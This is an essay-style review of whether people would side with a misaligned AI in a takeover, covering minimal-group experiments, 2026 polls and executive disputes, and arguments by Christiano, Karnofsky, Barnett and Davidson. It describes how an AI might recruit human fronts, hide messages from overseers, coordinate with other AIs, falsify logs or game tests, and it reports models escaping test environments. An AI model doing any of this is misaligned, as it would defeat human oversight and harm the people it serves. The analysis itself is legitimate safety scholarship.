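# Species solidarity, stigma and backlash as limits on human collaboration with AI

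## What it would mean to side with an AI, and what might stop people

Species solidarity means people favouring and standing by one another, as fellow humans, over an artificial intelligence (AI). It matters in AI safety because of the fear that a powerful AI system might try to take control from people and that some people might help it. Writers on the subject disagree about how many would help and what would limit that number.

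The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line. Training often means letting the system act, judging the results and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a good judgment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to a research workshop, described how this can go wrong. A system can earn good judgments by doing good work, but also by flattering its judges, writing code that breaks the tests they run on it, or falsifying the logs they will read afterwards. Penalties for such tricks may teach the system to behave well or to avoid detection, and Christiano finds it unclear which. In the extreme case, AI systems that had jointly disempowered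 humanity would face no correction.

That outcome is a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the will of most people. Christiano calls this "total human disempowerment".

### Why an AI might want human help

Software has no body and cannot legally own property, and it runs on computers whose owners can switch them off. An AI trying to keep running against its developers' wishes would therefore benefit from human help. A human ally could rent a building and fill it with servers in his own name, so that the site looks to the authorities like any other small business. He could also sign contracts, open bank accounts and do physical work, such as collecting a delivery, repairing a machine or handling chemicals in a laboratory. A sympathetic minister or company director could delay an investigation. In return, the AI might offer money, profitable inventions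 or a promise of good treatment once it was in charge. It might also use threats.

Christiano thinks a different route is more likely, and human allies matter much less in it. In his scenario, before anything goes wrong, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and would do the fighting in a war. He expects that if they all turned against people at once, they would succeed without anyone having to smuggle them anything. When he gave the talk, he thought the world was still some way from that point, and that people would probably have survived if every system trained by deep learning, the method behind current AI, had revolted that day. A takeover would therefore need less human help if people had already handed more work over to AI.

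People have taken up AI quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that 1.2 billion people, about one in seven worldwide, were using the company's products, mainly ChatGPT, each week in September 2026.

### Using AI, backing it and collaborating with it

Few of those 1.2 billion people have sided with an AI. Asking a chatbot to draft a letter is just using AI. People who invest in an AI company, lobby against a law that would restrict it or campaign for legal rights for AI systems are supporting the AI industry or its political causes. A collaborator knowingly helps a hostile AI, for instance by renting servers for a system he knows is evading its developers. The word recalls people who helped occupying armies in wartime.

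A person who helps an AI is a collaborator only if they know they are helping it, and otherwise they have been duped. A landlord who rents a warehouse to a front company without knowing that an AI is behind it has not sided with the AI. An engineer who unlocks a door under threat, knowing whom she is letting in, has collaborated, though how harshly other people should judge her is a separate question.

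There is almost no direct evidence about collaboration in this sense, because no AI system has yet attempted a takeover that people could have joined. Psychologists and pollsters have measured whether people use AI, trust it, like it and want laws against it. Inferences from these findings to collaboration can be wrong in either direction. A patient may reject an AI's diagnosis because he doubts its competence, but that doubt gives him no reason to refuse a hostile AI that has plainly shown it is competent. Conversely, a programmer who works with AI all day may be the first to report a system that asks her to hide something.

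Surveys and experiments mostly report the average person's attitude or behaviour, but collaborators would come from the edge of the distribution. A population that is loyal on average can still contain a great many exceptions.

### The counterforces

A person who might collaborate with an AI first has to be willing to help it. He may then say so openly or keep quiet about it. He also has to act, and the act has to achieve something. The forces that might hold collaboration back affect different stages of this process.

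| Counterforce | What it is | Where it could act |
|---|---|---|
| In-group favouritism | Treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, even when the grouping is trivial | Willingness |
| Algorithm aversion | Preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better | Willingness |
| Stigma | The loss of standing a person suffers for an association with something others disapprove of, here AI | Open declaration, and sometimes willingness |
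| Punishment | Legal penalties or private revenge against collaborators | Action |
| Organised backlash | Campaigns, laws, strikes or sabotage against AI | Success |

Stigma deters a secret collaborator only if he fears exposure or has come to share the general disapproval. Punishment deters only people who think human courts will outlast the takeover attempt; Western European countries purged wartime collaborators after the occupier had lost. Organised backlash can limit what a collaborator is able to hand over, even if it doesn't change his mind, by keeping AI out of the power grid or winning a law that makes shutdown easier.

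The strength of stigma and punishment probably varies with how open the conflict is. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) linked the disgrace of being a "renegade" or "traitor" to the intensity of the conflict between the groups. They argued that in an intense conflict, people find it hard even to conceive of joining the other side, and those who do face powerful sanctions. If this is right, present attitudes to AI, which most people encounter as a product, understate the hostility a collaborator would face in an open struggle. It also implies that someone who rents servers to an AI early, while its aims are still in doubt, would act when disgrace and penalties are weakest.

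### Tajfel's minimal groups

The case for species solidarity starts from in-group favouritism. The classic evidence for this favouritism comes from experiments that Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran around 1970 to find out whether people favour their own group even when the groups have nothing to fight over. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), they planned to start with almost meaningless groups and add features one at a time until discrimination appeared, but it appeared at the first step.

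The first subjects were 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, who already knew one another, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The experimenters showed them clusters of dots, asked them to estimate the number, and told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another version, the boys chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and learned whether they were in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. The experimenters had actually assigned the boys to groups at random.

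Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of grids, dividing points worth small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never award anything to himself, and he had no quarrel with the other group and no contact with his own.

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys split the points more or less evenly. When the recipients came from different groups, the boys tended to favour their own. An open psychology textbook from the American college CNM gives an example in which a boy awards 8 points to a member of his own group and 3 to the outsider, though he could have given them 13 each. Otten's example is a choice of 11 and 9 over 12 and 11. Set side by side, the pairs show what the favouritism could cost:

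| Points to own group's member | Points to other group's member | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 11 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | 1 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |

A boy who picks 8 points for a member of his own group and 3 for a member of the other, over 13 for each, gives his fellow member five fewer points. The choice makes sense only if he wants his group to come out ahead. Tajfel and Turner report that the boys cared more about maximizing the difference between the groups than about maximizing their own group's gain. Their explanation is that people base part of their self-esteem on the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others.

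The boys tended to favour their own group, but they also tried to be fair, which popular accounts tend to leave out. Tajfel and Turner call fairness an influential strategy too, and Otten writes that it strongly guided the allocations.

An obvious objection is that the boys did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answer that, in reports collected after the sessions, only a tiny minority of subjects had any idea of the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always conform to it. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique from 2026, makes the stronger objection that the procedure removes everything people normally consider when they share something out, such as merit, need and past dealings, and leaves group membership as almost the only information they have. That seems right, so although the experiments show how little it takes to start a preference for one's own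 side, they are a poor guide to how strong the preference remains when people know a good deal about whom they are dealing with, as they would with an AI they had used for years.

The basic finding has held up well. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, cite a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though the amount varied. They also summarise Pechar and Kranton's review of four decades of experiments. Favouritism grew when the experimenters gave group members a sense of common fate, reminded them of loyalty or led them to see the other group as immoral, and it shrank when the experimenters stressed equality. An AI that openly attacked people would give them both a common fate and an immoral opponent. A friendly AI companion asking for a favour would give its user neither, and the user might not see the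 exchange as one between groups. Tajfel and Turner place behaviour on a scale according to how far personal ties or group membership govern it, with dealings between old friends near the personal end and soldiers in battle near the group end.

### How strong a preference is

Psychologists report the strength of a preference like this as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, in an experiment in *Is Social Categorization Spatially Organized in a “Mental Line”?*, forty people joined a team named for a colour they preferred and rated their feelings about their own team and the other team on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own team averaged 3.04 and the other 2.56, a gap of 0.48. The standard deviations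 were 0.77 and 0.87, or about 0.82 taken together, and 0.48 divided by 0.82 gives a d of 0.58.

That is a medium effect, and the ratings for the two teams overlap considerably. If the ratings follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the scores for people's own team fall below the average score for the other team. An equally strong preference for humans over AI would be easy to detect in a laboratory, but a large minority of people would hardly feel it.

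### Where favouritism gives way

The boys in Tajfel's experiments could not pay themselves, whereas a hostile AI looking for allies would offer to pay its collaborators. Experiments in which participants can also reward themselves are therefore closer to a collaborator's situation. Otten describes one by Harvey and Bourhis in which participants divided Monopoly money between themselves, their own group and the other group. They kept the most for themselves and favoured their own group with what remained. Group membership did limit self-interest slightly in an earlier study by Turner, where people took a little less for themselves when the other recipient belonged to their own group. People therefore still favour their own group when they can reward themselves, but nothing in these results suggests that this favouritism would lead them to refuse a large bribe.

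In-group bias may also be weaker when people are distributing harm. Otten reports that merely belonging to a group does not reliably bias people when they distribute punishments instead of rewards, although the studies that Pechar and Kranton reviewed were divided on this. Giving an outsider less money is also quite different from wanting to fight him, or wanting to punish a member of one's own group who helps him.

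People also tend to favour their own group less when it is plainly inferior on something important, and the CNM textbook notes that they may even come to favour the other group. Humans could be in that position if an AI outperformed them at most tasks. But Tajfel and Turner add that losers are more likely to accept their place when they think the contest was fair, and few people would think that of a takeover.

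Both groups in all these experiments were human. The argument that people would unite against AI depends on their treating the whole species as their own group in the same way.

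## The case that humans would close ranks

On 21 September 1987, President Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that people often forget how much unites them, and that perhaps they needed "some outside, universal threat" to remind them. He said he occasionally thought about "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat. These lines come near the end of a long speech (Reagan Library, 1987), and Reagan followed them immediately with a plea for peace, suggesting that war was an alien force "already among us".

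The rest of the speech is a fair test of the idea. Nuclear war threatened everyone in 1987, yet Reagan used part of the speech to demand that the Soviet Union leave Afghanistan and to tell the Nicaraguan delegation that its government had betrayed its own revolution. He also reported that Washington and Moscow had agreed in principle on a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Similar cooperation between enemies might be enough to stop most collaborators, since rival governments can still jail people who rent servers to a hostile AI.

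In 2020, the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray applied a similar idea to machines. They proposed that the spread of robot workers could make people less prejudiced against one another, because foreigners and people of other faiths seem much like oneself when compared with a robot. They reported experiments that supported this idea. They called the resulting outlook panhumanism, the perception that all humans share one identity that outweighs race, religion or nation. The robots they had in mind competed with people for jobs, and a believer in species solidarity would expect hostile machines to have a stronger effect.

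### The argument in steps

As a prediction about collaborators, the idea becomes a chain of four claims.

1. An AI is the most foreign outsider people could meet. Even an enemy soldier has parents and gets hungry, and an AI has no body at all. That is a fact about AI, but whether people feel it to be foreign is an empirical question. A chatbot that learned to talk from human writing may seem quite familiar.
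2. A takeover threatens everyone, so everyone has a reason to resist. This is mostly true by definition. It is an empirical question whether people would recognise the threat in time, and whether they would resist it themselves or leave that to others.
3. People would hate and punish anyone who helped the AI. This is an empirical prediction. Tajfel and Turner's account of how groups treat traitors in an intense conflict supports it.
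4. Knowing this, few would try. This is empirical too, and it depends on would-be collaborators expecting to be caught and punished.

In this argument, loyalty and fear can each restrain people whom the other does not. Someone who cares nothing for humanity may still refuse to collaborate for fear of prison, and someone whom no court could reach may refuse out of loyalty. If one adult in ten lacked the loyalty, one in ten lacked the fear, and the two were independent, only one in a hundred would lack both. The true share would probably be higher, because someone who despises other people's opinions is likely to be short of both. Even one in a hundred is a million people in a country with 100 million adults.

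A defender of the argument could add that an AI would have less reason than a human occupier to keep rewarding its collaborators. An occupying army needs local officials and police for as long as it stays. An AI that had won and could run factories and power stations by itself would no longer need human helpers, and they would have no way to hold it to its promises. Opportunists ought to foresee this, but people who take bribes don't always think that far ahead, and the AI could pay them in advance.

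### What a clear warning might do

The argument depends on people seeing AI as a common threat, and a warning event might convince them of this. This would be an incident, well short of a takeover, in which an AI acted against people so openly that nobody could explain it away.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay about AI with human-level abilities across the board, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how a clear alarm helps people act together. People who see smoke while sitting among strangers often stay in their seats because each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm may add little to what they can already smell, but once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. By the same reasoning, an undeniable attack by an AI could unite governments that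 each hesitate to restrain their own industry first. However, Yudkowsky doubted that AI would ever provide such an alarm.

Some people inside the industry want governments to prepare anyway. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if AI starts to advance beyond human control. A conditional plan is attractive partly because people who disagree about whether the danger is real can still agree on what to do if it appears. But the plan works only if governments recognise the danger when it appears and act together, as believers in a warning event expect them to.

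Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this expectation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some testing while they added safeguards. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late.

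That month the industry split over calls for a coordinated slowdown, even as fears grew that AI could escape human control, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Its leaders were already promoting different remedies in July. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that reach China. A day later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for giving "personal superintelligence" to as many people as possible, to guard against control by a few companies and governments.

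Those who believe a warning event would unite people can reply that the breakouts were not clear enough. The breakouts began in tests, the companies announced them, and anyone who wished to could blame bad engineering. The reply is fair, but believers would have to say in advance what sort of event they mean. If "clear" just means whatever finally unites people, no failure to unite could count against the theory.

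### The row of November 2026

Public opinion in the United States was already firmly on the side of human control. An Associated Press poll found that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success, with the catastrophes left out. In *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo reported the results:

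| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

41% of respondents did not reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. More people would presumably reject rule by an AI they knew to be hostile. But the question was about a future world, and answering it carried no risk.

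A dispute broke out among AI executives over the same question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on 25 November, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills's sources were people familiar with discussions inside the company. The reasoning she described is that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone alive, refusing to hand over control would be irrational, or even unethical.

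Mills linked this outlook to Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude, its AI model, not to undermine human oversight.

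Amodei responded on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He treated automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate matter, and had mixed views on it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

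Amodei's rivals had already taken the same side. Three days before, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a conference that month that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, made the case for species solidarity in religious terms, saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

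None of these men defended a handover, but they disagreed about who was sincere. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Among the well-known executives, Elon Musk came closest to dissenting when he repeated his old forecast that people will live alongside superintelligence "like pet Labradors". That is a prediction rather than an endorsement, and he has also backed technology meant to help human brains keep up.

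### Public agreement and private views

Executives' public statements are good evidence of what they think their audience would punish. Being suspected of favouring AI rule was damaging enough for Amodei to publish a long denial within hours. His company had been on the stock market for a week, and its shares fell below their opening-day price that same Wednesday. Mills also reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they feared it was feeding a public backlash. This supports the claim that people would condemn anyone who sided with an AI.

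It is much weaker evidence about what anyone privately believes, because an executive who feared the backlash would say the same things as a sincere one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

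Several people who know the industry describe private opinion as much less united. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that AI companies had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and businesses. He opposes this "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar view from an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other. According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is one observer's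 estimate about a small and unusual group.

Supporting a handover is also very different from collaborating. Most of the people Teslo describes want to give power to an AI only once they are satisfied that it is benevolent, and many of them work on preventing a hostile one. The argument for solidarity applies less well to a smaller group, whom Teslo has overheard saying that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She does not think this view is common, but people who hold it may not see a takeover as a threat, and so would lack the reason to resist that everyone is supposed to share.

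Ball's resigned majority may matter more because there are more of them. Most of them would prefer humans to stay in charge, but a person who is sure that AI will end up in control has little reason to fear what a human court might do to him afterwards.

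## The case that humans would divide and that a few would be enough

Some critics of the solidarity argument grant that most people would stay loyal to their own kind, but think an AI could manage with the few who did not. Others doubt there would be a human side to be loyal to, because they expect future conflicts to set some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs.

### Why a few allies might do

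Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the first case in 2022. He asked who would win if a great many AI systems turned on people together, leaving aside why they might. He assumed that the systems would be about as capable as skilled humans because he wanted to show that the danger does not depend on superhuman intelligence.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He supposed that training the first human-level system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers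 and more copies. The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the estimate of 300 million were ten times too high, there would still be 30 million skilled workers that didn't need sleep.

A population like that would need little human labour, but people could switch it off. Karnofsky therefore thinks that the AIs would want property where nobody would interfere with them, and that a fairly modest amount would be enough at first. If a human ally were the legal owner of the site, the authorities in most countries would need a reason to search it or to ask who really made the owner's decisions.

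Christiano's scenario requires few such people, because in it AI systems already run most of the economy. Karnofsky also considered the opposite case, in which people move slowly and allow only a handful of human-level systems. He did not find it much safer, because a single AI that got loose would have little competition for computers, and a few human friends could help it multiply. If he is right, deploying AI cautiously removes one danger but makes each collaborator more valuable to an AI that escapes.

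### Deception, threats and promises

Karnofsky expects AIs to win human help by deceiving people, threatening them and making them promises that may be sincere. Human loyalty would work against only some of these methods.

Loyalty and fear of disgrace can't stop people who have been tricked into helping an AI, because they don't know they are helping one. Only better checks on ownership and control would catch such cases.

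Even a loyal person may give in to threats. Karnofsky was especially worried about threats to political leaders and to the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs, since one frightened person in such a position could do more for an AI than thousands of willing admirers.

An AI could test people's loyalty to other humans by telling them that it will probably end up in charge and will then treat its friends better. It might mean this. A recruit only has to think that helping is a better bet than refusing, even if he isn't certain that the AI will keep its word. That judgment depends heavily on who he thinks will win.

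Suppose a man with no loyalties thinks there is a 10% chance that a victorious AI would reward him for helping, and a 50% chance that human courts would convict him if the AI lost. Suppose also that his help would not change the result. If he gives the AI a 90% chance of winning, his chance of a reward is 9% and his chance of prison is 5%. Helping is then worthwhile even if he wants the reward only a little over half as much as he wants to avoid prison. If he gives the AI a 10% chance, he has to want the reward 45 times as much as he wants to avoid prison. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the resignation Dean Ball described in the AI industry could matter.

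### Why people might hesitate to act

Karnofsky thinks everyone else might hesitate to stop the AIs even after their plans came to light. People could see that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly in some ways, but the full scale of the threat might still be unclear. By then the AIs might also have human friends and the means to do serious damage. He compares the AIs to many small countries today, which larger powers could defeat but hesitate to attack.

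A reader of Karnofsky's argument objected that an AI takeover differs from a civil war. Each faction in a civil war hopes to gain, but almost everyone would lose from a takeover and so would have a reason to cooperate against it. This version of the solidarity argument is a good reason to expect most governments and most of the public to resist eventually. It has less force against the claim that a few collaborators would be enough, and the reader conceded that humanity's record on global problems is far from flawless.

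The weaker point in Karnofsky's case is that he stipulated, rather than argued, that the AIs would all conspire. Any of the 300 million AIs could expose the others, and people could reward one that did.

### People who would want to help

The human allies of AI that Karnofsky describes mostly want a reward or are afraid of something. A half-serious essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around April Fools' Day 2025 added people who would help gladly. Its author called them traitors and quislings, after the Norwegian politician who governed for the German occupiers, and divided them into two kinds. "Rationalists" share the AI's aims. "Believers" or "friends" are devoted to the AI itself and may not care about its aims.

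The essay illustrates this with an AI that wants to make paperclips and uses nuclear blackmail to get its way. A rationalist thinks this is an improvement, because he likes paperclips and believes a single nuclear power might bring world peace. A believer prefers staples and doesn't follow the reasoning about nuclear weapons, but he congratulates the AI and fights anyone who resists it.

The joke's distinction is useful because solidarity would have to restrain the two kinds of helper in different ways. A rationalist has weighed humanity's interests and reached an unusual conclusion, and argument might still change his mind. Ruxandra Teslo overheard people say that it might be acceptable for something better to replace humans. They come close to this type, though nothing suggests that they would help a hostile AI. A believer treats the AI as a friend or partner, so his loyalty favours the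 AI. Tajfel and Turner noted that group membership counts for little between old friends, and someone who has confided in an AI for ten years may think of it as an old friend.

The author thought believers the greater danger and pointed to attachments people had already formed: the popularity of companion chatbots, the hundreds of thousands of people who follow an AI entertainer called Neuro-sama, and a Japanese man who married a virtual singer. These cases show that people can grow fond of software much simpler than the AI in the essay, but not that any of them would help it against other people. Many would surely be horrified to learn that a companion had been plotting, as they would be if it were a husband or wife. But they might not believe it, and the companion could give them its own account.

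The author admitted to having no numbers, and had left the essay in draft for two years because he or she had tried and failed to make an estimate. The author proposed that researchers study conversations from companion services, but recognised that users would want those kept private. As an illustration, if one in a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would knowingly help a hostile AI, that would be 1,200 people, and if one in ten thousand would, it would be 120,000. Most of them would have no money, authority or skill that an AI could use, though nobody has measured that share either.

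### Sides that mix humans and AIs

All this assumes that a collaborator crosses a line between humans and AIs. Barnett (2020) questioned that line in an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. The running series of notes is by a writer who is more optimistic about AI than most of the safety community. He doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected unaligned AIs, meaning ones that do not share human goals, to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and acquire property. He compared them to genetically engineered people, who might well become cleverer than everyone else. He would expect most of those people to work within existing institutions, because trade would serve them better than revolt.

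Barnett also rejected the moral premise of species solidarity. He thinks that AIs trained on human writing will probably be conscious and share many human concepts, and he called the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless". A person who agrees with him would see no general duty to take the human side and would judge each dispute on its merits, as if it were between two people. Such a person need not want to help a hostile AI, and Barnett does not propose that anyone should.

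If conflict breaks out, he expects some AIs and some humans to face other AIs and other humans, because the sides in a war can be divided in many ways and he sees no strong reason for the line to fall exactly between species. He gave estimates, which he described as sketchy, of a 15% chance that the most powerful AIs would present a basically united front before they had made humans obsolete, and a 25% chance that the AIs inside a single leading company would.

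Rivalry between states makes it easy to imagine some humans siding with an AI against other humans. One possibility that Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, discussed in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* was that an AI attempting a takeover would offer technology and other advantages to countries that worked with it. If an AI escaped from an American company and a government hostile to the United States took it in, the officials who protected it would probably think of themselves as patriots. Their neighbours might admire them, and no court in their own country would try them.

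Rivalry between countries might protect even an AI that had recruited nobody. Governments that feared spies and air strikes could put their most advanced systems in hardened sites with their own power supplies, which would also be hard for alarmed citizens of the same country to enter.

### What becomes of loyalty

If both sides contain humans and AIs, a preference for humans doesn't tell people which side to join. Each side could accuse the other of selling out humanity and point to the AIs in the enemy's ranks as proof. The word "traitor" would still carry a stigma, but people would use it against opponents at home or abroad, as they do now.

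Tajfel's experiments fit this view as well as they fit the solidarity argument. If schoolboys who knew one another could divide over dots and paintings, adults could divide over which AI to trust. The boys had no outsider to unite against, whereas an AI attack might give people one. But to unite, people would have to see it as an attack by AI in general. In a mixed war, they would see a particular enemy using its AI while their own AI defended them.

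A serious difficulty for Barnett's position is that a peaceful AI and a patient hostile one may behave the same way while they are weak. Both would keep their bargains, make friends and ask for rights. In a reply beneath Barnett's entry, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that an AI was not very likely to feign friendliness until it could seize the whole world, but thought the possibility still deserved serious attention. If it happened, people who had campaigned for the AI in good faith would have helped it without being collaborators.

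### Rule by division

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, thinks a misaligned AI could deliberately create sides that include both humans and AIs. It could offer greedy people a chance to increase their power and use each bargain to gain influence for itself, as he believes the conquistadors did. Someone who accepts doesn't have to care for AI. He might be a general who wants to be president and sees the AI as a tool against his rivals.

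Davidson adds that someone trying to seize a country would probably take risks with AI that a more cautious government would avoid. He might rush it into the armed forces without proper safeguards, or carry out an AI adviser's plan that he only half understood. At first he would be reckless rather than a collaborator, but by the time he learned the AI's goals, he might depend on it too much to turn back.

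For this reason, Davidson's remedies target ambition. He favours independent audits of AI systems, openness about what they can do, and clear rules for their use in government and the military. These checks make it harder for anyone to seize power illegitimately, so an AI has less to offer an ambitious person. Appeals to human loyalty would have little effect on someone who already plans to rule other humans. But that person has a selfish reason to be careful, since an AI strong enough to put them in power may be strong enough to remove them. The mechanism Davidson describes therefore works best while the AI's hostility is hidden or in doubt.

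*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models the infighting between people who worry most about the harm AI does now, such as artists losing their livelihoods, and people who worry most about future harm. The model uses game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when their results depend on one another's choices. It helps explain why groups under a common threat have benefited from uniting, and why those threatening them have benefited from dividing them. Both incentives exist at once, though believers in solidarity tend to cite the first and sceptics the second. The infighting Park and Tegmark describe began without any scheming by an AI.

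### Whether the AIs would stay divided

A conflict with humans and AIs on both sides requires the AIs to oppose one another, and not everyone expects them to. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that several rival AIs of at least human ability could hate each other and still join forces. Very capable AIs might hide messages in ordinary text without people being able to detect them. They might also agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of all their goals. Humans could not safely join that agreement, because they could not check whether the successor cared about them.

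The essay's main argument does not depend on such technology. Its author imagines a member of a small tribe whose land two colonial powers both want. The powers are old enemies, so the tribesman offers each his help against the other. But they meet each other far more often than they meet him, and they understand each other's hints. Each soon learns of his offers and uses them as leverage in talks with the other. They settle with each other and cut him out. AIs that could negotiate with one another much faster than with people might do the same to a human who tried to play them off against each other.

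A commenter replied that the essay had chosen an easy target. Some AIs would probably partly share human goals and would gather around humanity as a natural point of agreement. The fully misaligned ones might then band together out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. This reply makes the mixed coalition plausible again, but only if some AIs are partly aligned and people can tell which. Humans could also offer courts and contracts that outlast a particular deal, which an outlaw AI could not.

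The objection supports human solidarity less than it may seem to. Even if the AIs united, humans would not all unite against them. The tribesman's story does contain a warning for collaborators, since he is a clever man who overrates his place in other people's plans. But people would have to heed it in advance, and ambitious people tend not to.

### Where the views part

Believers in solidarity and those who expect division disagree on six points that evidence could bear on.

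| Disputed point | What the solidarity view expects | What the opposing views expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of pro-human bias | Nearly everyone feels it, and it withstands money and affection | It is real on average but leaves many exceptions |
| Effect of a common threat | Nations and parties set their quarrels aside | Rivals look for an advantage over one another |
| Durability of distrust | People stay wary of AI however useful it becomes | Wariness fades as AI improves and people grow used to it |
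| Force of stigma and punishment | Fear of disgrace and prison stops most would-be collaborators | They keep quiet, or expect the AI to win before a court can try them |
| Reach of organised opposition | Campaigns and laws keep AI away from the positions where it could do most harm | Opposition wins in some places while governments and companies elsewhere carry on |
| Number of collaborators needed | So many that ordinary people's loyalty decides the outcome | So few that the exceptions decide it |

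Karnofsky could concede most of the first five points and still be right, provided an AI needs very few human collaborators. Someone who expects mixed coalitions can be right even if it needs many, because whole countries might take part. That view depends most on how rival governments respond to a common threat, since an AI would have no state to shelter it if the threat truly united them.

Not everyone holds all the views in one column. Barnett sees no good reason to favour humans as such, but he expects society to restrict AI heavily even if safety campaigners do nothing, because he thinks it overregulates most technologies.

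## How strongly people favour humans over AI

Someone who treats an AI worse than a person may be biased, or may have noticed that the AI behaves differently. To tell these apart, experimenters keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what participants believe about the partner. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) did this with 2,234 people recruited online in the United States. Every player in the game was human, but some appeared on the others' screens as AI.

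### One round of the game

Three players have 12 points to divide, and any two of them can settle the division and leave the third with nothing. Players propose a division by clicking on a cell in a grid, where each cell is one way of dividing the points, and they have no other way to communicate. A deal is final once at least two players have stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. A point is worth 25.5 pence at the start, and its value falls steadily to zero over two minutes.

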